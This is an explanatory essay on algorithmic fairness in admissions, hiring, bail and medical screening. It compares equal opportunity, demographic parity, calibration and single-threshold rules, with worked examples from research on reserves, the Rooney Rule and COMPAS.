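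One objection to affirmative action, known as mismatch, is that students admitted with lower scores would have done better at a less demanding college. Testing this requires comparing similar students at different colleges, so a low graduation rate among these students at one college (low precision) does not establish mismatch. A student with a 40% chance of graduating from a selective college might have a 50% chance elsewhere, or only a 30% chance if the other college spends less on teaching. Where mismatch does occur, the extra help in Rawls's approach, such as tutoring, may be a better remedy than refusing admission.

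Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML*, express both theories as formulas. They separate a person's circumstances, c, from effort, e, which stands for everything the person is accountable for. If F is the distribution of benefits under some policy, Rawls's theory requires that for any two circumstances c and c′ and every level of effort e,

F(· | c, e) = F(· | c′, e)

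Roemer's theory replaces e with the person's rank in effort among people in the same circumstances. Suppose effort means years of education and the circumstance is sex. Alice and Bob each have five years of education, Anna has three and Ben has seven. Rawls's formula gives Alice the same job prospects as Bob. Roemer's gives her the same prospects as Ben, because each of them ranks first among applicants of their own sex. Bob, who ranks below Ben, may then get a worse job than Alice.

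Heidari and colleagues show that several statistical criteria follow from these formulas once someone decides what people deserve. Rawls's formula becomes equalized odds if people deserve a benefit exactly when they are qualified, and demographic parity if everyone is equally deserving. On this account, the choice between the two criteria is a moral judgement about whether people can take credit for being qualified.

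Arif Khan and colleagues think that this misreads Rawls. His principle governs how institutions distribute opportunities over whole lives, so they argue that no statistic about a single decision can satisfy it. They accept Heidari and colleagues' treatment of Roemer. Both accounts still give equal opportunity a limited role. Heidari and colleagues warn that past injustice may have affected who counts as qualified, and if it has, equalized odds rests on a false assumption about desert. Arif Khan and colleagues hold that equal error rates make the contest fair but do not change life chances.

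### Objections to fairness defined by merit

Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, criticize the general practice of defining fairness as equal treatment of people with equal merit. In their model, merit M is whatever the decision-maker wants to predict, such as a worker's productivity, and accepting someone costs c. With D = 1 for accepted people and D = 0 for everyone else, the decision-maker maximizes

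E[D × (M − c)]

It therefore accepts everyone whose expected merit is greater than c. Suppose merit is a yes-or-no matter and an employer who cares only about profit can predict it perfectly. The employer then hires every qualified applicant and nobody else. Precision and true positive rates are equal across groups, so the employer is fair by definition, whatever caused the groups to differ in merit.

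Kasy and Abebe's first objection is that such definitions make inequalities look legitimate as long as merit explains them. Hardt and colleagues see the same property as a strength. They disagree about whether the decision-maker's goal is also a good standard of justice. An employer's interest in productivity explains why it hires productive people, but does not show that people who had no chance to become productive have been treated justly.

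The second objection is that these definitions cover only how the algorithm treats people. A foundation that gives equally qualified rich and poor students the same chance of a grant satisfies equal opportunity, but it would reduce inequality more by favouring the poor students. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) makes a broader version of this criticism. He argues that an algorithm's statistical properties are at best loosely connected to what happens to people, which depends on the organization that uses the algorithm.

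Kasy and Abebe make the second objection precise by separating merit from the outcome that matters to the person, such as income. They then calculate how a small change in the decision rule affects profit, fairness and inequality. Each effect is a weighted average of the changes in applicants' chances of acceptance, with weights that depend on the kind of applicant. The weights for fairness and inequality generally differ, so a change that makes the decisions fairer can also make incomes more unequal.

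The third objection, which also counts against affirmative action, is that comparing groups hides inequality within them. If a college reserves 20 places for a disadvantaged group and fills them by test score, the places may go to the group's wealthiest members. The first objection does not apply to demographic parity, which does not refer to merit, but an institution can satisfy demographic parity without helping anyone who is poor. Kasy and Abebe would judge a decision rule by its effect on inequality across the whole population, and would also ask who has the power to choose what the algorithm maximizes.

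### Two counterfactual rules for the same applicants

Causal models can also represent the difference between judging people by their present qualifications and allowing for how they acquired those qualifications. Wang and colleagues do this with a simulated college where women have had less test preparation, which lowers their scores, and where the admissions committee also prefers men to women with the same score. A standard prediction model trained on the committee's decisions reproduces both disadvantages.

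Their rule for equal opportunities is that men and women with the same score should have the same chance. To apply it, they average the model's predictions for a man and a woman who both have the applicant's score.

Their rule for affirmative action also accounts for the effect of sex on the score. To estimate what an applicant would have scored as a member of the other sex, they take the other sex's average and add the applicant's distance from the average for their own. If women average 50 points and men average 60, they estimate that a woman with 65 points would have scored 75 as a man. The rule then averages the equal-opportunity decisions for the actual and estimated scores. Like Roemer's approach, it credits people for how they compare with others in the same position.

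| Applicant | Test score | Standard model | Equal opportunities | Affirmative action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a woman | 85 | 67% | 77% | 78% |
| B, a man | 85 | 84% | 77% | 76% |
| C, a woman | 65 | 57% | 69% | 70% |

The percentages are chances of admission. Applicants A and B have the same score, so the equal opportunities rule requires the same chance for both. The affirmative action rule requires different chances, because A earned her 85 points with less preparation. Wang and colleagues conclude that no decision can satisfy both rules, although a pure lottery would, because it doesn't use scores. A college admits the same proportion of applicants overall under either rule, so it can adopt the affirmative action rule without needing more places.

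Wang and colleagues also tested the rules on census data, predicting whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, with sex and race as the protected characteristics. They measured how much a person's prediction would change if the person had belonged to the advantaged group and their other characteristics had changed accordingly. This gap was 16.2 percentage points under the standard model, 14.1 under equal opportunities and zero under affirmative action. Most of the disadvantage came through the other characteristics, which the equal opportunities rule does not correct for. Accuracy fell from 78.6% under the standard model to 77.4% under equal opportunities and 77.1% under affirmative action.

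Unlike Hardt and colleagues' criteria, these rules do not use a target variable such as graduation. Accuracy here means agreement with the recorded decisions or outcomes, which in the college example come from the biased committee. The results also depend on a causal model that specifies whether sex affects test scores and by how much, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions are open to debate.

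### Quotas, bonuses and reserved places

Quotas, score bonuses and reserved places can all produce the same result if the institution already knows who has applied. Suppose a college admits rural applicants with at least 60 points and city applicants with at least 70. It could get the same result by adding ten points to every rural score or by reserving the right number of places for rural applicants.

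A bonus and a reserve differ when the college must fix its rule in advance. A bonus limits the gap between the thresholds but leaves the number of rural entrants uncertain, while a reserve guarantees that number if enough people apply but leaves the gap uncertain.

The effect of reserving places also depends on the order in which the institution fills its places. Suppose a college has 100 places and reserves 20 for a group that would win one in ten places in open competition.

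| Rule | Reserved places | Open places the group wins | Group's total | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reserve | None | 10 of 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Reserved places filled first | 20 | 0 of 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Open places filled first | 20 | about 8 of 80 | about 28 | about 72 |

If the college fills the reserved places first, they go to the group's 20 highest-scoring applicants. Ten of them would have won a place anyway, and the group's remaining applicants score too low to win an open one. The reserve then works as a minimum guarantee, and a reserve of ten places or fewer would change nothing. If the college fills the open places first, the group's strongest applicants take about eight of them and the reserve adds 20 more, which makes it an over-and-above reserve. Filling 28 reserved places first would admit the same people as filling 20 last, so the effect of a reserve depends on the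 order as well as the size.

From 1999, Boston's school system gave children priority for half the places at schools near their homes, as a compromise between supporters of neighbourhood schools and supporters of free choice. *The Demise of Walk Zones in Boston* (Dur, Kominers and colleagues, 2013) found that the compromise had almost no effect. Only 3% of applicants at one of the main entry points to elementary school would have received a different place without the priority.

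The reason was that Boston filled the neighbourhood places first. Those places went to local children with good lottery numbers, so the local children left to compete for the open half of the places had poor numbers. Reversing the order would have sent 8.2% more pupils at that entry point to a school in their own neighbourhood, almost three quarters of the largest change any neighbourhood priority could have made. Boston abolished the priority in 2013, after the findings became public. Reserves for disadvantaged groups work in the same way, although Boston's policy was not affirmative action for such a group.

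Many people overlook the order in which reserved and open places are filled, even when they stand to gain from understanding it. In *Reversing Reserves*, Pathak, Rees-Jones and Sonmez (2020) asked 1,013 Americans to choose between pairs of reserve systems. Participants played members of the group with reserved places and earned more if they chose the system that gave them the better chance of admission. About 40% of choices fitted a rule that was correct except that it ignored the order. A government could therefore announce a larger reserve, fill it first, and give a group fewer places with little risk that people would notice.

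India deliberately uses both orders. Its 1950 constitution provides for affirmative action but, as *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) points out, contains no formula for carrying it out, and the Supreme Court has supplied much of the detail. "Vertical" reservations cover Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes, Other Backward Classes and Economically Weaker Sections. These are over-and-above reserves, so universities and government employers fill the open places first. "Horizontal" reservations cover people with disabilities and, in several states, women. These are minimum guarantees within each vertical category, and *Affirmative Action in India with Hierarchical Reservations* (2026) explains that institutions must fill them before the category's other places.

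Combining the two kinds caused trouble for 25 years. Sönmez and Yenmez (2021), in *Can Economic Theory Be Informative for the Judiciary?*, trace it to a procedure that the Supreme Court laid down in 1995. Suppose that an office has two open posts, one of which must go to a woman, and one post for Scheduled Castes. The applicants are:

- two men from the general category, with 95 and 90 points;
- a man from a Scheduled Caste, with 85 points;
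- a woman from a Scheduled Caste, with 80 points;
- a woman from the general category, with 70 points.

The man with 85 points got the Scheduled Caste post. Under the 1995 procedure, only women from the general category could use the guarantee for women among the open posts, so the woman with 70 points got the other job. The woman with 80 points would have gotten it if she had concealed her caste.

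By June 2021, India's higher courts had dealt with more than 2,000 cases about horizontal reservations. In December 2020, the Supreme Court abandoned its procedure for applying these reservations. Sönmez and Yenmez had already proposed a procedure that opens the places guaranteed to women to all women. They prove that their procedure is the only one that meets the court's new requirements, provided that nobody qualifies for more than one horizontal reservation.

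The law does not say how to count somebody who qualifies for more than one guarantee. A woman with a disability could count towards the guarantee for women, the guarantee for people with disabilities, or both. *Affirmative Action in India with Hierarchical Reservations* notes that counting her only once can produce more affirmative action, because another person must then fill the second guarantee, but it may also lower the merit of those selected.

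Indian rules can also combine reserved places with bonuses. *Inconsistency of Score-Elevated Reserve Policy for Indian Affirmative Action* (2023) discusses one interpretation of a 2008 judgment, under which anyone may compete for the places reserved for Other Backward Classes, but members of those classes receive ten extra points when they do.

### When a quota improves selection

Two groups of researchers have shown that a quota can raise the quality of the people an institution selects when the institution's judgements are wrong in particular ways. This runs against the usual assumption that quotas lower quality.

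*Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) studies the Rooney Rule, which the American National Football League adopted in 2002 and which required a team looking for a head coach to interview at least one minority candidate. In the paper's model, a committee picks finalists from a majority group and a minority group. Candidates in both groups have a hidden potential drawn from the same distribution, in which a few people are far better than the rest. The committee judges majority candidates correctly but divides the potential of each minority candidate by a bias factor greater than 1.

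The simplest case is extreme bias, where the committee ranks every majority candidate above every minority one. If it picks two finalists, it takes the best two from the majority. Under the Rooney Rule, it replaces the second of these with the best minority candidate. Let z be the expected potential of the best majority candidate, α the number of minority applicants for each majority applicant, and δ a number that is smaller when potential is more concentrated in a few stars. Then:

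expected potential of the second-best majority candidate = z × δ / (1 + δ)

expected potential of the best minority candidate = z × α^(1 / (1 + δ))

The rule improves the shortlist if the second value is larger, which happens when

α > (δ / (1 + δ))^(1 + δ)

With δ = 1, the rule can help only if there is more than one minority applicant for every four majority applicants. When potential is more concentrated, the rule can help even if minority applicants are much rarer, because the best person in a small group can easily be better than the second-best person in a large one.

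Less extreme bias must still be quite large for the rule to help. With δ = 1 and groups of equal size, Kleinberg and Raghavan's formula gives a break-even bias factor of about 1.85, so the rule helps only if the committee rates minority candidates' potential at less than about 54% of its true value. If there are half as many minority applicants as majority ones, that threshold falls to about 35%. If there are a quarter as many or fewer, the rule lowers the expected quality of the shortlist however biased the committee is.

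These results depend on the assumptions that potential has the same distribution in both groups and that the committee cannot correct its own bias. They also depend on the shape of the distribution. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that if potential has an upper limit and the groups are the same size, the rule improves a two-person shortlist under any bias, given enough applicants. *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (2022) extends this work to people who face bias on more than one ground, and argues for requirements that cover combinations of groups.

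Kleinberg and Raghavan acknowledge the concern about stigma, that if the rule brings in weaker candidates, it may strengthen the stereotypes it was supposed to counteract. The economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury modelled a related worry, that quotas can weaken people's incentive to become qualified. However, *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias* (2020) cites research in which contact with other groups and evidence contradicting a stereotype helped reduce bias. It is plausible that the rule could either strengthen or weaken stereotypes. Which effect dominates probably depends on whether the additional candidates turn out to be good, so stigma is most likely where the bias was small to begin with.

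Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020), in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, show that a quota can also help when nobody is biased. True quality again has the same distribution in both groups, this time a normal one. The institution sees each person's quality plus random noise, with more noise for one group than the other. They prove that demographic parity always raises the average quality of the people selected, compared with picking the highest estimates regardless of group.

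The reason is that a very high estimate is more likely to be luck if it comes from a noisy source. Suppose that two groups are equally large and that true quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The institution measures one group exactly. For the other, it adds noise that varies as much as quality itself, so an estimate of 2 indicates an expected quality of only 1. If the institution selects 10% of all candidates, the model gives these results:

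| How the institution selects | Accepted from the noisy group | Accepted from the exact group | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest estimates, ignoring groups | 13.8% | 6.2% | 1.39 |
| Demographic parity | 10% | 10% | 1.50 |
| Highest expected quality, allowing for noise | 6.2% | 13.8% | 1.53 |

Demographic parity helps here by taking places away from the group with noisier evaluations. That may well be the disadvantaged group, for example if the institution has little experience of judging its members. The quota then lowers the disadvantaged group's share of places, which affirmative action is supposed to raise.

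An institution that knows how noisy its estimates are can do better by allowing for the noise. Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2021) show in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance* that an institution that does this selects too few people from the noisy group when places are scarce. Demographic parity raises that group's share, as defenders of affirmative action would want, but lowers average quality. In the example, quality falls from 1.53 to 1.50. They also prove a general limit on the loss.

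Results can also change when selection has two stages. The 2020 paper considers an institution that applies demographic parity to a shortlist and then learns the true quality of everyone on it. It finds that parity improves the final selection when the shortlist is either only slightly longer than the number of places or very long. For shortlists of intermediate length, parity can make the final selection worse, but by much less than it improves it in the other cases.

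In both models, a quota improves selection only because the institution's scores are not calibrated within groups. Kleinberg and Raghavan's committee scores minority candidates too low, and Emelianov and colleagues' group-blind institution treats noisy estimates as accurate. If an institution accepted the people with the highest calibrated scores, no quota could increase the expected number of qualified people it accepts. An institution with good records of how people turned out could therefore correct its scores instead of adopting a quota. The argument from quality is strongest for institutions that lack such records or, like Kleinberg and Raghavan's committee, cannot correct their own judgement.

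## The case for one standard for everyone

Equal opportunity and demographic parity usually require a different threshold for each group. Some critics object to this and would apply a single threshold to the most accurate scores available, so that two people with the same estimated merit get the same decision. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that practitioners have long built risk assessment tools on this principle.

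### Why true positive rates differ under a single threshold

In Population One, a college with no limit on places and a threshold of 0.5 accepts everyone with a score of 0.8 and rejects everyone with a score of 0.3, regardless of group. Even so, qualified people in group A are twice as likely to get in as those in group B.

| Group | Qualified people with a score of 0.8 | Qualified people with a score of 0.3 | True positive rate |
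|---|---|---|---|
| A | 240 | 60 | 80% |
| B | 80 | 120 | 40% |

The rates differ because qualified people in group B more often have unpromising records. If n(r) is the number of people in a group with score r, and the scores are calibrated, then

true positive rate = (sum of r × n(r) over scores above the threshold) / (sum of r × n(r) over all scores)

Group A's true positive rate is (0.8 × 300) / (0.8 × 300 + 0.3 × 200), or 240 out of 300. This rate depends only on the threshold and the distribution of scores, so if everyone faces the same threshold, any gap in true positive rates must come from a difference between the groups' score distributions.

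Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality, and they first encountered it when testing human decisions for discrimination. To find out whether an institution holds two groups to the same standard, one has to compare the least promising person it accepts from each group, the person at the margin. True positive rates also count people far above and far below the margin, so they can differ even when the standard is the same.

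To raise group B's rate to 80%, the college must accept 80 more of its qualified members. Only 30% of the people it has refused are qualified, so it has to accept about 267 of the 400 people in group B with a score of 0.3, including about 187 who are unqualified. It still refuses all 200 people in group A with the same score. With the gains and losses used earlier, the college's total gain falls from 240 to about 133.

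The figure of 267 depends partly on the applicants the college refuses from group A. Suppose the 200 low scorers in group A had scores of 0.1 instead of 0.3. The college would still refuse them, and nothing about group B would change. But fewer of them would be qualified, so group A's true positive rate would rise to 92%, and equal opportunity would then require the college to accept about 349 low scorers from group B. A critic can say that the standard for group B should not depend on how weak group A's rejected applicants are, while a defender can answer that qualified people's chances really have become more unequal.

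The two sides disagree about whom to compare. Defenders of equal opportunity compare people who would graduate, and a future graduate in group B is half as likely to get in. Critics compare people whose records look the same to the college. The college cannot tell which of group B's low scorers would graduate, so it can only help those who would by also accepting others with the same record.

Better predictions do not always narrow the gap. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, in *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning*, show that ordinary training with no fairness rule tends to produce calibrated scores. They also prove that the closer a score comes to the best possible one, the more strongly it violates equalized odds and demographic parity. This is compatible with the argument by Hardt and colleagues that equalized odds becomes easier to meet as prediction improves, because the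 two claims concern different improvements. An institution that uses its existing data better will bring out real differences between the groups' score distributions. New data that separate qualified from unqualified people can shrink the gap, and perfect prediction removes it.

### When equal rates harm members of both groups

A single threshold also has a justification in terms of costs and benefits. Let v₁ be the value of accepting a qualified person and v₀ the value of accepting an unqualified one, which is negative. Accepting someone with score r has an expected value of r × v₁ + (1 − r) × v₀. This is positive when

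r > −v₀ / (v₁ − v₀)

The college either gains or loses one unit, so its threshold is 1/2. The formula does not include group membership, so the best threshold is the same for everyone if the values are.

In a 2023 extension of their paper, Corbett-Davies, Goel and three co-authors apply this reasoning to diabetes screening. A blood test takes time and causes some discomfort, and it helps only patients who have the disease. The best risk threshold for screening is therefore the burden of the test divided by the benefit of early treatment. If the benefit is 50 times the burden, doctors should screen everyone with a risk of at least 2%.

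One study estimated the risk of diabetes for about 15,000 American adults from their age, body mass index and race. About 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of white Americans have the disease. Medical researchers have suggested screening people with a risk of at least 1.5%, which would mean screening 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. To screen 75% of each group, doctors would have to raise the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lower it to 1% for white Americans. Equal screening rates would harm members of both groups and help nobody, because some Asian Americans would miss a test worth having and some white Americans would take one that was not worth the trouble.

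The same reasoning applies to equal opportunity, since any move away from the best threshold harms the patients it affects. However, the conclusion depends on several features of the example. The patient bears the burdens of the test and receives its benefits. Diabetes is not infectious, so the decision doesn't affect anyone else, and there are enough tests for everybody. The risk estimates are accurate, and the test is equally valuable to all patients with the same risk.

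College places lack the first of these features. An applicant with a 30% chance of graduating may still want a place, even if the college would rather not admit her. Equal opportunity can therefore benefit people in group B while making the college worse off. It harms group A without helping group B only if the college equalizes downwards. In Population One, the college loses less by complying that way.

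Corbett-Davies and Goel prove that for almost every set of score distributions, the best single threshold violates demographic parity and gives the groups different false positive rates. "Almost every" means that equality could occur only by coincidence, like two randomly chosen decimals being identical. The theorem concerns exact equality and does not establish how large the gaps will be, so an institution that tolerates a difference of a few percentage points may find a single threshold close enough.

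### The cost of equal rates in bail decisions

When a judge decides whether to detain a defendant before trial, a mistake can harm either the defendant or a future victim. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, used records of 3,377 black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida, to estimate the downsides of applying fairness rules to these decisions. The news organization ProPublica had collected the records to investigate COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black people as risky more than twice as often as white people.

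Corbett-Davies and colleagues trained their own model to estimate the probability p that a defendant would be arrested for a violent crime within two years, using all the available information except race. If c is the burden of detaining someone, measured in crimes prevented, each detention has an expected value of p − c, so the best rule without a fairness constraint is to detain everyone for whom p is greater than c. Kasy and Abebe's profit-maximizing employer follows the same formula, with merit in place of risk.

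The researchers then looked for the thresholds that would prevent the most violent crime while detaining 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS had classified as medium or high risk. They did this with a single threshold and under each of three fairness rules, and averaged the results over 100 random splits of the data.

| Rule | What must be equal for black and white defendants | Detainees whom a single threshold would release | Increase in violent crime |
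|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share detained | 17% | 9% |
| Predictive equality | Share detained among those who would not commit a violent crime | 14% | 7% |
| Conditional parity | Share detained among those with a similar number of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The last column shows the estimated increase in violent crime by released defendants, compared with the single threshold. Predictive equality is the same as equal opportunity if a defendant counts as qualified for release when he would not commit a violent crime. To achieve it, a court that detains 30% of defendants would have to change its decision about roughly eight in every hundred, detaining about four whom the single threshold would release and releasing four riskier ones in their place.

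The single threshold also has a drawback, which is that it detains 40% of black defendants and 18% of white ones. Among people who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detains 32% of black defendants and 14% of white ones. Corbett-Davies and colleagues attribute the gap to different distributions of risk, which arise partly because black defendants in the county more often had prior arrests.

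The study estimates how much violent crime would rise under equal opportunity for release, but it does not show that the increase is unacceptable. Someone who finds it intolerable that harmless black defendants are more than twice as likely to be jailed might accept 7% more violent crime to prevent it. The estimate also covers only one county, counts arrests instead of crimes and leaves out long-term effects. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that courts have other options, such as supervising defendants outside jail or offering them services that make reoffending less likely.

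### Group goals as part of the objective

Many economists accept the case against equal error rates without insisting on a single threshold. In *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) imagine a social planner who acts for society as a whole. She wants both to select productive people and to make outcomes more equal between groups. They prove that even with this concern for equality, she should build the prediction model solely for accuracy, using every characteristic that helps it predict, including group membership. She then sets a lower threshold for the disadvantaged group.

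The planner needs to rank people within each group, so if she made the model less accurate for the sake of fairness, she would choose worse candidates from the disadvantaged group as well as from the other. Rambachan and colleagues find that this holds even if the data are biased. If managers underrate one group in performance reviews, the planner can correct for it by adjusting the threshold, but she needs some idea of how large the bias is.

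This form of the critique allows affirmative action. Corbett-Davies and Goel likewise accept group-specific standards when a decision has wider effects. A lender might use them to improve the long-run distribution of wealth, and a college might do so because a diverse student body benefits all its students. They write the value of accepting a person with score r from the disadvantaged group as

value = r + λ

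where λ is how much the college values an additional student from that group. The term λ works exactly like a score bonus. In Population One, with a threshold of 0.5, a bonus above 0.2 would lead the college to accept all 400 low scorers in group B, and a smaller one would lead it to accept none. The college has to decide openly how much it would give up for a more diverse class. Under equal opportunity, the size of the adjustment follows from the groups' score distributions, whatever the college values.

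To show the harm this difference can do, Corbett-Davies and Goel simulated a college with a million applicants and places for a quarter of them. The admissions committee wants a well-prepared class and more students from a disadvantaged group, but its members disagree about how to balance the two. The researchers imposed five fairness definitions in turn, including equalized odds, with "qualified" meaning that the applicant would graduate if admitted. In every case, another policy would have admitted both a better-prepared class and more students from the disadvantaged group. Economists call the constrained policies Pareto dominated, meaning that an alternative is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one.

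They prove that this result holds generally for equalized odds. A college on the best possible frontier must use a threshold within each group, because otherwise it could replace an admitted student with a stronger rejected applicant from the same group. With two groups, it has two thresholds, which must fill its places exactly, equalize true positive rates and equalize false positive rates. Two thresholds can meet all three conditions only by coincidence.

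The proof does not cover demographic parity or equal opportunity, because each adds only one condition to the limit on places. Equal opportunity can still be dominated if it sets a higher threshold for the disadvantaged group, which may happen when the score identifies that group's qualified members especially well. The college could then improve on both aims by replacing the weakest students admitted from the other group with stronger applicants it had rejected from the disadvantaged group.

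The argument also assumes that the committee cares only about preparation and diversity. Someone may also think that a college owes qualified applicants an equal chance, whichever students end up being admitted. A policy that serves this third aim can be worse on the other two without being dominated. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that people may value fair procedures on principle, but think defenders of most statistical criteria have not explained what principle supports those criteria.

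Maximizing the number of qualified people needs a justification too. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, argues that most definitions of algorithmic bias reflect the decision-maker's interests, because they treat bias as a departure from profit maximization. This criticism applies strongly to a lender who uses a single threshold because it is profitable, and much less to the model of Rambachan and colleagues, in which the planner values equality directly.

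### Coins and rooms

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Brian Hedden (2021) argues that a prediction can be fair without equal error rates, even when groups have the same base rate. He imagines that each person receives a weighted coin at random, labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The people then go at random into one of two rooms. An algorithm uses the number on each person's coin as their score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5.

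In Hedden's example, the coins land heads at exactly the rates on their labels. In the results below, heads means qualified and a prediction of heads means accepted.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| People and labels | 12 at 0.75; 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6; 10 at 0.4 |
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| Acceptance rate | 60% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
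| Precision | 75% | 60% |

Hedden considers eleven statistical criteria of fairness. The algorithm satisfies calibration within groups but violates the other ten, including demographic parity and equal opportunity. Yet it uses the one relevant fact about each person, ignores which room they are in, and predicts as well as anyone could. Hedden concludes that it is perfectly fair, so none of the ten criteria is necessary for fairness.

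The logic is sound, because one fair case that violates a criterion shows that fairness does not always require it. The result is harder to apply to society. Hedden grants that race and sex, unlike the rooms, have been grounds for oppression and influence people's characteristics. He also describes a version in which people acquired their characteristics unjustly, but they still enter the rooms at random, so everyone has the same chance of entering the room with the clearer cases. A defender of equal opportunity could accept the result for random groups and still hold that the criterion is necessary for groups whose membership shapes people's prospects.

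In *People are not coins* (2023), Corinna Hertweck summarizes a reply in which she and three co-authors argue that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints. The coins differ from ordinary predictions in at least one clear way. A coin's label gives the chance for that particular coin, while a lender bases a borrower's score on how other people with similar records behaved, so a careful borrower can be refused because of what those people did.

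Hedden defends calibration by arguing that using a score with different meanings in different groups would amount to treating people differently because of their group. His coin example does not show that fairness requires calibration, because the scores in it are the true chances, so calibration cannot fail. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen doubts Hedden's argument, pointing out that in ordinary hiring, people do not think a lack of calibration is enough to make a decision unfairly biased.

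Another problem is that everyone belongs to many groups. COMPAS scores are close to calibrated by race but less so by sex. Among defendants with a score of seven, 60% of white defendants and 61% of black defendants reoffended. By sex, the figures were about 55% for women and 65% for men. Calibrating scores for both race and sex still does not guarantee calibration for narrower groups, such as young black women. Requiring calibration within every possible group would include groups of one person, for whom only a perfect prediction is calibrated. A calibration requirement therefore needs an account of which groups matter, just as equal opportunity does.

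Hedden's conclusion also concerns predictions, not the decisions people make with them. An institution could use a fair score unfairly. He mentions different thresholds for different groups as one way to respond to injustice, alongside reparations and tax reform. His argument therefore supports calibrated scores but not necessarily a single threshold. Someone can consistently hold that fair predictions must be calibrated and that a fair allocation of loans must give qualified people in every group the same chance.

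### Error rates as evidence

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that calibration is the wrong measure of fairness because it concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant with a certain score, while fairness usually concerns what the judge does. She considers error rates more relevant because they describe what happens to people who would or would not have reoffended.

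Hellman favours comparing the ratio of false positive rates to false negative rates. The false negative rate is the share of qualified people whom the institution refuses. In Population One, the single threshold gives group A a false positive rate of 30% and a false negative rate of 20%, a ratio of 1.5. Group B's rates are about 7% and 60%, a ratio of about one ninth. Most of the college's mistakes about group B are refusals of people who would have graduated, while its mistakes about group A are evenly divided between false positives and false negatives.

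Hellman thinks unequal ratios are a reason to suspect unfairness, but are not unfair in themselves. The data may be biased, or the algorithm may be adding to an earlier injustice. Hedden accepts that unequal error rates can be some evidence of unfairness, and Hardt and colleagues also offered their criterion as a way to find possible problems. All of them therefore disagree less about what to investigate than about what an institution should do if it finds no fault in its data.

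The strength of the evidence depends on what else could explain the gap. Population One has a large gap even though its scores are calibrated and the college applies the same threshold to everyone. An investigator would still need to find out why fewer people in group B have high scores, because the cause may be an injustice that arose before the college made its decision.

### What counts as an accurate score

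A single threshold treats people who appear equally qualified alike only if a given score means the same thing in each group. Scores can differ in meaning when the model leaves out group membership. For example, Asian Americans have diabetes more often than white Americans of the same age and body mass index, so a model without race underestimates their risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that a 1.5% threshold on such a model corresponds to a true risk of about 1% for white patients and 3% for Asian patients, so doctors using it would hold the two groups to different standards.

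The case for one standard can therefore conflict with the idea that institutions should ignore race and sex. Hellman reaches a similar conclusion, starting from the aim of reducing unequal errors. She thinks the most promising way to do this is to make predictions more accurate, including by using race to select which other facts go into a model's prediction. Unstable housing, for example, might predict reoffending better for white defendants than for black ones.

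Calibration does not guarantee accuracy, because a calibrated score can be very coarse. Suppose the college gave all 500 people in group B a score of 0.4, the group's base rate. The scores would still be calibrated, but applying the same threshold of 0.5 to everyone would exclude all of group B, including the 100 people who used to score 0.8.

A lender could do the same by basing scores only on applicants' neighbourhoods. If black and white residents of each neighbourhood default equally often, the scores are calibrated by race, but the lender can still refuse creditworthy black applicants because they live in areas with high default rates. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods.

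Coarse scores can also favour a group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a judge who detains anyone with at least a 30% risk of reoffending. In both races, 20% of defendants reoffend. The judge gives black defendants scores of 10%, 20% or 40%, and detains those who score 40%. He scores every white defendant at 20%, so he detains none of them. In both examples, less information moves people's scores towards their group's average, and the effect depends on whether that average is above or below the threshold.

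This can happen without any intent to discriminate. When Corbett-Davies and Goel added errors to the recorded age and body mass index of Asian patients, the share of these patients above the screening threshold rose from 81% to 97%, although the scores remained calibrated. Checking for equal opportunity would help expose some of these cases. When the college gives everyone in group B a score of 0.4, the group's true positive rate falls from 40% to zero, even though the scores are still calibrated.

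Critics of equal opportunity can answer that an institution should use all the relevant information it has. This requirement rules out the dishonest college, lender and judge, but not an institution that never collected good information about a group. In Population Two, the college uses everything it knows and applies one threshold, yet qualified people in group B still have a much lower chance of admission. The distributions that critics use to explain such gaps depend partly on the institution's own records.

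Hardt and colleagues would make the institution bear more of the losses from poor records. Corbett-Davies and Goel would instead have institutions weigh the benefits of better data against the cost of collecting them. They note that a few facts about each person often provide most of the predictive power, so an institution may be able to make its scores much more informative without complete records.

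## Which fairness criteria can hold together

To satisfy all these positions, a college would need calibrated scores, equal chances for qualified people and equal acceptance rates. Since 2016, researchers have proved that institutions usually cannot combine such criteria when base rates differ between groups. They often call the best-known result "the impossibility theorem", but each proof rules out only a particular combination. Equal opportunity is compatible with several other criteria taken one at a time.

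### How base rates link precision and error rates

Chouldechova's equation relates four quantities from the four-cell table. For a group of N people, let p be the base rate, t the true positive rate and v the precision.

1. The group has p × N qualified members, and the college accepts t × p × N of them.
2. These people are a share v of everyone it accepts from the group, so it accepts t × p × N / v people in total.
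3. The others it accepts, t × p × N × (1 − v) / v people, are unqualified.
4. The group has (1 − p) × N unqualified members. Dividing the third number by this one gives

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × t

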